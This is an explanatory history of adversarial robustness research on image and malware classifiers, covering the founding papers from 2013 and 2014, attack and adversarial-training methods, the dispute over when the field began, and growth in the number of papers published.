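# How adversarial robustness research became an organized field after 2013

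## What adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. A network that recognises the object in a picture may label the same picture an ostrich after a change too faint for a person to notice. Spam filters and malicious-file detectors have the same weakness, and people have a direct motive to exploit it there. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay correct on such inputs, and the term also refers to research aimed at achieving it. That research took its present shape in a few papers from 2013 and 2014. By February 2023 it had dedicated workshops, shared tests, a US defence programme and an academic conference.

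Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that turn a list of numbers into a label. A colour picture from the test collection CIFAR-10 is 32 by 32 pixels, or a list of 3,072 numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. An attacker alters the picture by adding a second list of 3,072 numbers, called the perturbation and usually written δ. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the standard definition in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. An attack on a picture x succeeds if the model's top label for x + δ differs from the correct one and the size of δ does not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 under the "L∞" measure of size, which is the largest change to any single value. Each of the 3,072 values can therefore change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full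 brightness.

Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share of test pictures for which no δ within the budget fools the model. Researchers cannot try every δ, so they run a set of strong attacks and measure the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more pictures.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which sets out the limits on what an attacker knows and may change. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues took the idea from computer security and described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, the numbers set by training. A black-box attacker can only send the model inputs and see its answers. Such an attacker can train a substitute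 model and attack that, in the hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the target. An example that fools both is said to transfer. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence.

Evasion attacks target the inputs to a finished model. Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the area, treats both as optimisation problems for the attacker, while *When Not to Classify* (2017) adds a third type, in which the attacker reconstructs a secret model by querying it many times. All three belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems. Adversarial examples are its evasion branch, which Carlini (2018) called a "specific sub-field" in a reading list for newcomers.

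### Three founding papers

Carlini lists the paper by Biggio and colleagues as preliminary reading. Earlier evasion research had dealt mainly with linear classifiers and similar models. The new method worked on any classifier with a smooth internal score, including small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both. Suppose the score is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts with a malicious file, computes the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. If a step takes the file beyond the permitted distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the limit.

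The team first tried this on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, altering a "3" so that a linear SVM classified it as a "7". The more practical test was detecting malware in 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, using classifiers that looked at how often certain structural keywords occurred. Removing keywords can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add them. With the alarm threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to get a malicious file past the linear SVM.

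The attack also worked without access to the target model's internals. The researchers trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by querying the target, and attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often. Neural networks resisted the plain method much better, but this was because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files, which left the procedure no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the altered file towards typical harmless ones let the attack make progress again. The changes did not have to be invisible, since a malicious PDF has to work rather than look innocent to a human reader.

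In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that deep networks misclassify after barely perceptible changes. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network assign it, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. This problem cannot be solved exactly for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error on the chosen label.

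They tested small networks trained on MNIST, AlexNet (a large network trained on ImageNet photographs), and a network of about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million YouTube images. They report finding a close adversarial example for every network and every sample. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps. Random noise is far less damaging. On MNIST, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable.

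The finding with the largest consequences was transfer, in which examples made to fool one network also fool another, though its rate varied more than the paper's summary suggests. Examples made for one small MNIST network fooled another with a different layout 20.3% of the time, but only 6.6% in the opposite direction. Larger random noise fooled neither. To rule out a shared training set as the cause, the team split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Minimal perturbations made for a network from one half fooled its counterpart from the other half 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise of similar size. Enlarging the perturbations beyond the minimum, from about 0.06 to 0.1, raised the rate to 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

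Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy extremely improbable pockets of the space of possible images. A test set would almost never hit these pockets, yet they would lie close to every ordinary image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. The researchers added that they did not deeply understand how often such pockets occur.

### The linear explanation

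A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reversed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable primarily because they behave too much like linear models, and that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each shift pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-sized image, take n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1:

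3,072 × 8/255 × 0.1 ≈ 9.6

Each input changes the score by only about 0.003, but these changes add up over many inputs. If the standard logistic function converts the score to a probability, a shift of 9.6 can lower a model's confidence in the right answer from 99.2% to 0.8%.

If every input shifts by 8/255 but the signs are random, the contributions to the weighted sum mostly cancel. With weights of size 0.1, the typical total is 8/255 × 0.1 × √3,072, or about 0.17, roughly 55 times smaller than when every sign matches its weight. This is why networks that tolerate heavy noise can fail on a faint perturbation with the right signs.

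For a neural network, the analogue of the weight is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each input. The paper's fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the error:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error, θ the network's weights, x the input and y its correct label. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a change small enough that people can still read the digits, this single step gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with rescaled inputs and ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for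 the linear view.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network fools others. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, their gradients will point in similar directions, and one perturbation will fool them all. The researchers took examples that fooled a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, then compared the labels in cases where the simpler model was also wrong. The linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial-basis network, which is much less linear because its units respond only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

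### What later work accepted and disputed

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument's central step. They pointed out that the shift in score grows with the number of inputs, but so does the ordinary score, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many inputs, and trained a linear SVM on each version. The change per pixel needed to fool the model on 99% of test digits was about 0.16 in both cases. They also built a toy problem on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. Images in one class have a black right half and images in the other have a white one, and the only way to cross the boundary is to repaint the right half grey.

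The toy problem refutes the literal claim that linearity is sufficient. The enlargement test is narrower, however, because stretching a digit spreads the same signal over the extra pixels. When added inputs carry little information about the class, the ordinary score need not grow as fast as the attack's effect. Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts so that it lies close to the data.

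Multi-step attacks show another limit of the theory. If the error were exactly linear within the budget, one step would be the best possible attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step method and 45.8% against a 20-step one. They also observed that for small budgets the error is often linear enough for the two kinds of attack to find nearly the same examples, so linearity seems to be a good local approximation that fails as the budget grows.

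A rival account attributes adversarial examples to the data rather than the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary pictures contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They perturbed each training picture until a standard model misclassified it, then labelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new dataset looked entirely mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified ordinary test pictures with good accuracy, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since separately trained models will learn the same fragile patterns.

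Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) supports this by identifying "adversarial bugs", examples that do not depend on non-robust features. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set of images it confidently assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of that class. A set that large passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets, but this is a correlation, and the researchers' derivation of the link relies on a simplified model.

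Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The linear explanation remains part of the answer, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes it in its background section as the proposed primary factor. Researchers adopted the 2014 paper's practical methods with much less disagreement, using gradients to find adversarial examples with little computation and training models on those examples.

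### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on a small network, but their attack was too slow for wide use. With the one-step method, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a maxout network's error on adversarial MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or above. The adversarially trained network also made slightly fewer mistakes on clean digits. When it misclassified an adversarial example, however, its confidence was still 81.4% on average.

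Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, as a min–max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, L is the model's loss (its error on one example), and E is the average over pictures x with labels y. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed δ that increases the loss most on each picture. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on those worst cases. If the worst-case loss were close to zero everywhere, no attack within S could succeed.

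The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget and takes repeated small gradient-sign steps, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. PGD reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starts around a single picture, which led the researchers to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered, because at large budgets networks trained on one-step examples had no resistance to PGD.

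Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with a budget of 8/255, kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tested. When the attacker had to work from a separately trained copy, the lowest accuracy was 64.2%. Each training update took seven attack steps on top of the usual pass through the network, roughly eight times the computation. The method also worked well only on much larger networks. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and *Ignition Phase* (2025) still describes this kind of loss as common.

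## What counts as an organized subfield, and when this one began

Researchers can take up a method such as adversarial training one paper at a time, without meeting or building anything in common. An organized subfield needs more than that. Its organization leaves signs that an outsider can observe and date, and five of these markers matter for adversarial robustness:

- a body of papers and authors, meaning that several groups publish on the subject, go on doing so and cite one another;
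- dedicated workshops, whose announced subject is attacks on learning systems rather than security or machine learning in general;
- shared tests, meaning attacks, data and perturbation budgets that independent groups use to compare their defences;
- paid programmes and posts, meaning money or jobs whose stated purpose is the subject, as opposed to general grants that a researcher happens to spend on it;
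- a publication venue of its own, which takes papers on the subject year after year. A single special issue of a journal does not qualify.

This list draws on two accounts from the sociology of science. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) studied the phage group, biologists whose work on viruses that infect bacteria helped to found molecular biology. He drew four stages from the case, which Harvey (2012) summarises in *Social Research Glossary*. The first is a "paradigm group", two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way and may never have spoken to each other. The second is a network, in which pairs and trios keep in regular contact. The third is a cluster, typically three or more researchers with doctorates and their students, concentrated at one or a few institutions and often with a name that outsiders recognise. The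 fourth is a specialty, which has a "regular process for training and recruitment into roles" that institutions define as belonging to it. Mullins thought that most groups never affect the course of their science, and that those that succeed need a place to train students, a leader who can organize people, and money.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new fields as closer to social movements, in which people act together to change what their colleagues work on. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four propositions, two of which bear on the markers. A movement is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as funding, employment and prestige, and if its members have places where they can stay in contact with potential recruits. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he thinks it is largely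 a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science, because ideas win when their champions organize support for them.

Workshops provide the contact that Frickel and Gross describe, while programmes and posts provide the resources and also the defined roles in Mullins's last stage. The papers show co-authorship, one of the ties Mullins used to trace a group's growth. Mullins also borrowed from the historian Thomas Kuhn the idea that a mature specialty works on puzzles with rules about which solutions are acceptable. Shared tests set such rules, for example by fixing the perturbation budget and the set of pictures.

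The stages are only a guide to what to look for. Harvey objects that Mullins supported the general model with just a few unsystematic illustrations. Bettencourt and Kaiser concede in *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* that fields are hard to define and compare, even though people sense that they pass through similar stages.

Any single marker of a subfield can mislead. Many researchers can publish on a problem without knowing one another, which is the starting point of Mullins's model. A workshop may happen only once, or may cover so many topics that attacks on learning systems get a single slot. Shared data is weak evidence because the MNIST digits, which many early papers on adversarial examples use, were also used in a great deal of unrelated research. A funder can pay for work that few people would otherwise do, and the work may end with the money. A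 dedicated conference is the clearest sign, but this field got one only in 2023, so a history that relied on it alone would miss everything that led up to it.

### Attacks on learning systems before 2013

Several of these markers, or close equivalents, existed before anyone published an adversarial example for a deep network. The earlier work came from computer security, where spammers had been altering their messages for years to get past filters.

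*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), presented at a data-mining conference in Seattle that August, modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of word changes that would get a blocked message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The researchers computed this strategy and then the filter's best reply to it.

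They tested an ordinary spam filter and one built to expect an adapting spammer on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. With the lightest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the other filter missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other missed 164. These results depend on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and methods. In one version of the repeated game, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies, because the innocent-looking words that the spammer added in one round looked suspicious in the next and innocent again after that.

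A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Dalvi and colleagues had thanked Daniel Lowd for comments on their draft. Lowd and Meek studied what would now be called a black-box evasion attack, in which a spammer can only send messages to the filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. If the filter is linear and its inputs vary continuously, the spammer can closely estimate all its weights with a manageable number of queries. The lowest-cost disguise is then to change the single input with the most effect per unit of cost. Inputs that are only present or absent, such as individual words, are harder, and even finding out whether a given word matters can be intractable. But Lowd and Meek proved that, if every change costs the same, the spammer can find a message that gets through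 at no more than twice the minimum cost.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), by five computer scientists at Berkeley, took a wider view and classified attacks in three ways. An attack is causative if it alters the training data and exploratory if it only probes the trained system. It can target particular inputs or be indiscriminate. It can violate integrity, by getting something harmful accepted, or availability, by causing so many errors that the system becomes useless. For example, an attacker who trains an intrusion detector to reject legitimate traffic until its administrators switch it off is carrying out a causative attack on availability. *Wild Patterns*, the 2017 survey, still uses a version of this scheme.

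The Berkeley paper also has an early analysis of poisoning. The detector in question draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its data, treats anything outside as suspicious, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can place points on the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the harmful input that they want accepted, and so drag the average towards it. If the detector starts with N genuine points and the attacker supplies all later ones, moving the centre by D radii takes at least

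M = N × (e^D − 1)

points. With 1,000 genuine points and a move of two radii, that is about 6,400. The effort grows exponentially with distance, although an attacker with enough points and patience can move the centre as far as they like. Barreno and colleagues described their proposed defences as speculative and left a list of open problems, among them how to measure the effects of attacks so that one algorithm's security could be compared with another's.

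Meetings began soon afterwards. In 2007 the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial environments. NIPS's abstract for it, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, uses the phrase "adversarial machine learning" and gives as one aim to draw wider attention to security problems among NIPS attendees. The workshop led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. Laskov (2008) invited submissions in *CfP*, a call for papers posted to a mailing list on 23 January 2008. He wrote that the behaviour of learning systems in adversarial settings was "currently not well understood", and asked contributors what the trade-offs between accuracy and robustness might be. Nine years later, Mądry and colleagues measured one such trade-off when their adversarially trained network lost almost eight percentage points of accuracy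 on unaltered pictures.

The AISec workshop, on security and artificial intelligence, has lasted longer. It was first held on 27 October 2008 in Alexandria, Virginia, alongside a large security conference. The programme in dblp's *Proceedings of the 1st ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* (2008) lists nine papers and two keynotes. One paper, "Open problems in the security of learning", was directly about attacks on learning systems, and one keynote concerned private and secure machine learning. Most of the rest used learning for security or dealt with neighbouring subjects, including malware detection, worms, network flooding and a new kind of CAPTCHA. AISec was therefore a recurring workshop that included research on attacks on learning systems, but in 2008 it was not dedicated to that subject. It was also small, with 18 submissions to the fourth edition, according to Rubinstein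 (2011) in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*.

The German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl hosted a workshop on machine learning for computer security from 9 to 14 September 2012, according to the centre's own record, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012). *Wild Patterns* dates the workshop to 2013, probably because the two reports on it appeared that year.

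The centre's list of 29 participants includes many of the same people. Joseph, Tygar and Nelson had co-written both the Berkeley paper and the position paper at the first AISec. Laskov and his co-editor on the special issue, Richard Lippmann, attended, as did Lowd and Rubinstein. Nelson had written a master's thesis at Berkeley in 2005 and now coordinated the workshop from Tübingen, which fits Mullins's expectation that students will carry a successful cluster's work to other institutions. On Mullins's scale, the security researchers had a network and at least one cluster by 2012. That judgement rests only on author lists and attendance, which show no sign of jobs defined by the subject.

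### What the security researchers had and lacked

By the end of 2012 these researchers had a classification of attackers, evasion attacks with and without knowledge of the model, an analysis of poisoning, and a regular but broad workshop. They lacked shared tests, and participants at Dagstuhl identified a need for benchmarks of an algorithm's security. Evidence of funding dedicated to the subject is also hard to find. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge a fellowship awarded to one of them. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge the US National Science Foundation and a homeland security research agency, which shows that a security funder was willing to support such work in 2006, but not that anyone had set up a programme for it.

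Little of the earlier research dealt with deep networks, either. Its usual examples were spam filters, intrusion detectors and malware detectors, and the attacks with the strongest theoretical basis applied to linear models. Some researchers had concluded from this that nonlinear models would be safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and then attacked it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files when the detector was a nonlinear support vector machine. Šrndić and Laskov called this robustness surprising, admitted having no rigorous explanation for it, and guessed that the model's complex transformation of its inputs was too hard to invert.

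Biggio and Roli say the hypothesis was wrong, because the attack had in effect been a test for linear models. Reading that work led them to ask what would happen if someone designed the attack for the nonlinear model, and they answered with the gradient attack in the 2013 evasion paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. This is an early case of a defence that looked strong until someone designed an attack for it.

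Readership is harder to establish than methods. The organizers at NIPS in 2007 were still trying to attract their own community's attention, and the 18 submissions in 2011 suggest a workshop that regulars could have filled by themselves. Szegedy and colleagues released their deep-network paper in December 2013, and none of them is on Dagstuhl's list.

### The dispute over the starting date

Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* partly to correct what they call the primary misconception about adversarial machine learning, that it started in 2014. They say a growing number of papers on deep networks implicitly accept this date. In their history, the first seminal work is the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, followed immediately by Lowd and Meek's, and then by the Berkeley taxonomy in 2006. They cite the NIPS workshop, the special issue, Dagstuhl, and AISec, which was then in its tenth edition,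 as evidence that the field was well established before 2014.

Biggio and Roli also argue that, after 2014, researchers on deep networks independently found things that were already in the security literature. One example is the substitute model. A defence called distillation made deep networks look robust, but a later attack broke it by training a smoother substitute and attacking that. Biggio and Roli trace this idea to the limited-knowledge attacks in the 2013 evasion paper. Another example is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack for adversarial training in 2017. Biggio and Roli say that they and others had already used such attacks against other classifiers.

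Both men took part in the events they describe. Roli helped organize the Dagstuhl workshop, Biggio attended it, and several of the papers whose priority they defend are their own. Their dates mostly match the original documents, except for Dagstuhl's. The description "well-established" is more doubtful. In 2012 the workshop's organizers, including Roli, described the topic as "emerging as a major direction of research", and the field had one small recurring meeting that devoted only part of its programme to the subject. Of the five markers, the older work had a body of papers, arguably a dedicated workshop in 2007, and little else.

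The case for December 2013 draws on the same history. Biggio and Roli explain that the two groups behind the parallel discoveries had different aims. Their own group wanted to evade detectors that people have a motive to evade, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned. Szegedy's group expected that changing the label would require substantial changes to an object's background or shape, and was surprised at how little had to change. This result came from outside the security literature, and by Biggio and Roli's account it raised "enormous interest" among researchers in computer vision as well as in security. They count more than 150 preprints on the subject in the two years before their survey.

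Biggio and Roli complain that later researchers rediscovered existing results, but this rediscovery can also count against their date of 2004. People who independently find results that already exist are not reading the earlier papers or going to the earlier meetings, so in Mullins's terms they belong to a different network. The group that organized itself around the robustness of deep networks did not exist in 2004. The opposing view is that a field consists of its problems, and that a newcomer's ignorance of earlier solutions does not make a problem new. Both views are reasonable. Biggio and Roli are right about the age of adversarial machine learning as a whole, while the later date fits the narrower research on adversarial robustness that grew up around deep networks.

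The two origins also led researchers to measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a label, which is a sensible way to study how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli argue that this is a poor way to test security, because an attacker who is allowed a given amount of change will use all of it to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. They recommend plotting accuracy against the amount of change allowed, known as the attacker's budget. A model that does better on unaltered inputs may do worse than its rival as the budget increases, and a minimal perturbation would not show where their curves cross. The choice between 2004 and 2013 is therefore partly a choice between two ideas of what the research was for, although later work on robustness adopted the security researchers' habit of stating what the attacker can do.

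A paper's date also depends on what counts as publication. The timeline in *Wild Patterns* dates papers by peer-reviewed publication, which puts the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, a year after the evasion paper. Both were first released publicly in 2013.

The 2004 starting date isn't firm either. Biggio and Roli themselves mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. Barreno and colleagues trace the theory to Michael Kearns and Ming Li's 1993 journal paper on malicious errors in training data. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if an attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training points, which is about 9% for a 10% error rate. If a field starts with its first relevant paper, its starting date moves back whenever someone finds an earlier one.

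### How the choice changes the lag

The lag is the time from the starting date to a marker. One example of a marker is the workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS on 8 December 2017, which may not have been the first of its kind after 2013. Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues complain in the workshop announcement, *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, that machine learning still lacks clear formal definitions of security.

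| Starting date | Event | Lag to the 2017 workshop |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues present the spam-filter game | 13.3 years |
| October 2008 | First AISec workshop | 9.1 years |
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues release their paper | 4 years |
| 2014 | Peer-reviewed publication of the same paper | 3 to 4 years, depending on the month |

Moving the start from December 2013 back to August 2004 adds about nine years and four months to every lag. This affects early markers proportionally more than late ones, more than tripling the lag to the 2017 workshop but only doubling the lag to the first SaTML conference in February 2023, from about 9 years to about 18 and a half. The interval between the workshop and the conference is a little over five years either way. Claims about the order and spacing of the markers are therefore safer than claims about how long the field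 took to organize.

The starting date also affects which event counts as the field's first workshop. The 2007 and 2017 meetings took place at the same conference and had much the same subject. If the field began in 2004, the 2007 workshop was its first and came only about three years later. Security researchers were therefore not slow to meet, but over the next five years they did not gain a benchmark, a funding programme or a large audience. If the field began in December 2013, the 2007 workshop and the first five editions of AISec all took place before it existed.

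December 2013 is the better starting date for measuring how quickly adversarial robustness research became organized, because most of the people who later built its tests and its conference entered through the work on deep networks. However, Szegedy and colleagues' paper looks like a beginning because so much followed it, and any field will seem to have organized quickly if it is dated from its breakthrough. Starting from 2004 instead measures how long the problem existed before a large community took it up. A comparison with another field needs to use the same rule for both, because a field dated from its breakthrough will look faster than one dated from an obscure first paper, even if the two developed at the same pace.

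## How the number of papers grew

The easiest sign of an organized field to measure is a body of papers from groups that keep publishing on the subject. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before peer review, and several people have counted the ones about adversarial examples.

The best-known count is Nicholas Carlini's. He kept a list of every arXiv paper he found that was primarily about adversarial examples or used them extensively. He called the list unfiltered, meaning that he did not select papers for quality. On the page for his separate reading list for newcomers, which he last updated on 26 November 2019, Carlini put the total at more than 1,000. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the unfiltered list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025.

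A research group at Waseda University in Japan now continues the list automatically, using a classifier it trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier estimates the probability that a paper belongs on the list from the paper's words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that paper and rare elsewhere. Papers that score at least 40% go on the list. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers submitted since 15 September 2025, 226 of them in August, bringing the combined total to about 16,500.

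### Papers per year

The most detailed yearly figures for the early period come from *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, a report by Adversa AI, which sells advice on AI security and so has an interest in showing that the subject is growing. The company tried to collect every arXiv paper on adversarial machine learning since 2010. Its scope is wider than Carlini's because it includes poisoning and the theft of models or data, but 82.6% of the attacks it classified manipulate the inputs of a trained model.

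Adversa AI's series ends in 2020. For later years, the table gives an average based on the difference between Carlini's final total and Adversa AI's total of roughly 3,450 papers up to 2020. The last row is the Waseda count.

| Period | New papers | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | the same |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 times |
| 2016 | 56 | 2.8 times |
| 2017 | 218 | 3.9 times |
| 2018 | 617 | 2.8 times |
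| 2019 | 1,002 | 1.6 times |
| 2020 | over 1,500 | at least 1.5 times |
| January 2021 to mid-September 2025 | about 2,200 a year on average | not known |
| Mid-September 2025 to August 2026 | 2,806, or about 2,900 a year | not known |

Other counts from the same years suggest that Adversa AI's figures are about the right size. Adversa AI counted 274 papers for 2016 and 2017 together, while Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 over roughly the same two years. In August 2021, Akhtar and colleagues reported in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that over 3,000 papers had appeared on arXiv since the first survey of the subject. In a conference talk that year, *The History of Adversarial AI*, Neelou and Polyakov gave a total of over 4,000, but they founded Adversa AI, so their figure is an update rather than an independent check.

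The number of papers published each year passed 50 in 2016 and 200 in 2017. Any threshold for when a few papers become a body of work is arbitrary, but growth was so steep that the choice hardly matters. Both of these thresholds were passed within two to four years of December 2013.

The early rows probably make the growth look more sudden than it was. Adversa AI found only 14 arXiv papers from 2010 to 2013, including three from 2011, but AISec, which had a broader subject, received 18 submissions in 2011 alone. Security researchers seem to have rarely used arXiv at the time, so part of the jump after 2014 reflects the arrival of researchers who routinely posted their papers there.

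### How fast the numbers doubled

Carlini's list grew from 1,000 papers on 26 November 2019 to 13,697 on 15 September 2025. It doubled log₂(13,697 / 1,000) ≈ 3.8 times in just under 70 months, or about once every 18 months.

The true doubling time is probably somewhat longer, because "more than 1,000" is a minimum. By Adversa AI's count, the total passed 1,000 early in 2019. If papers arrived evenly through the year, it would have reached about 1,840 by 26 November. A list of that length would have doubled 2.9 times by September 2025, or about once every 24 months. Carlini's list was probably shorter because he used a narrower definition, so the doubling time was probably between 18 and 24 months.

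Even a corrected figure hides changes in pace, because old papers never leave a cumulative list. The total keeps rising even if researchers publish fewer papers each year. The number of new papers per year is a better guide, and its doubling time has lengthened a great deal:

| Period | New papers per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2018 | 5 to 617 | about 7 months |
| 2018 to 2020 | 617 to over 1,500 | about 19 months |
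| 2020 to 2025–26 | over 1,500 to about 2,900 | about 6 years |

The doubling time in the first row does not depend on the tiny number for 2014, since starting from the 20 papers of 2015 also gives about seven months. The last row is less reliable because it compares Adversa AI's count with Waseda's. If the Waseda list were limited to attacks on finished models, the fair starting point would be about 1,240 papers (82.6% of 1,500), and the doubling time would fall to about four and a half years. Either way, growth was much slower than in the 2010s.

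Growth first slowed in 2019, when output rose by a factor of 1.6 after roughly tripling or quadrupling in each of the previous three years. It slowed again at some point after 2020. Researchers published an average of 2,200 papers a year from 2021 to 2025, halfway between the 1,500 of 2020 and the 2,900 of the latest year. This average is what one would expect if output had risen by about 250 papers a year, in which case the percentage growth rate would have fallen. It is also consistent with other paths, such as a plateau followed by a second rise.

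There is some evidence that research on attacks against tabular models has plateaued. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 papers on attacks against these models, which work on tables of data such as loan records. Dating each paper by its first preprint where there was one, it finds a steady rise from 2018 to 2021 followed by a levelling off. The review suggests that interest in large general-purpose models may have drawn researchers away. With so few papers, this shows only that the slowdown was not the same everywhere.

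Waseda's list has 220 papers for July 2026 and 226 for August, compared with an average of about 248 a month from mid-September 2025 to the end of June. These counts don't suggest a new acceleration, but two summer months are too few to establish a decline, especially because conference deadlines affect when people post papers.

### The field's share of AI research

Between 2014 and 2018, the yearly number of papers on adversarial machine learning rose more than 120-fold. Some of this rise was part of a general boom in AI research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares publication numbers in five subfields and finds that growth sped up markedly in all of them after 2015. But AI research as a whole grew far less than 120-fold between 2014 and 2018, so the field's share of AI papers must have risen steeply.

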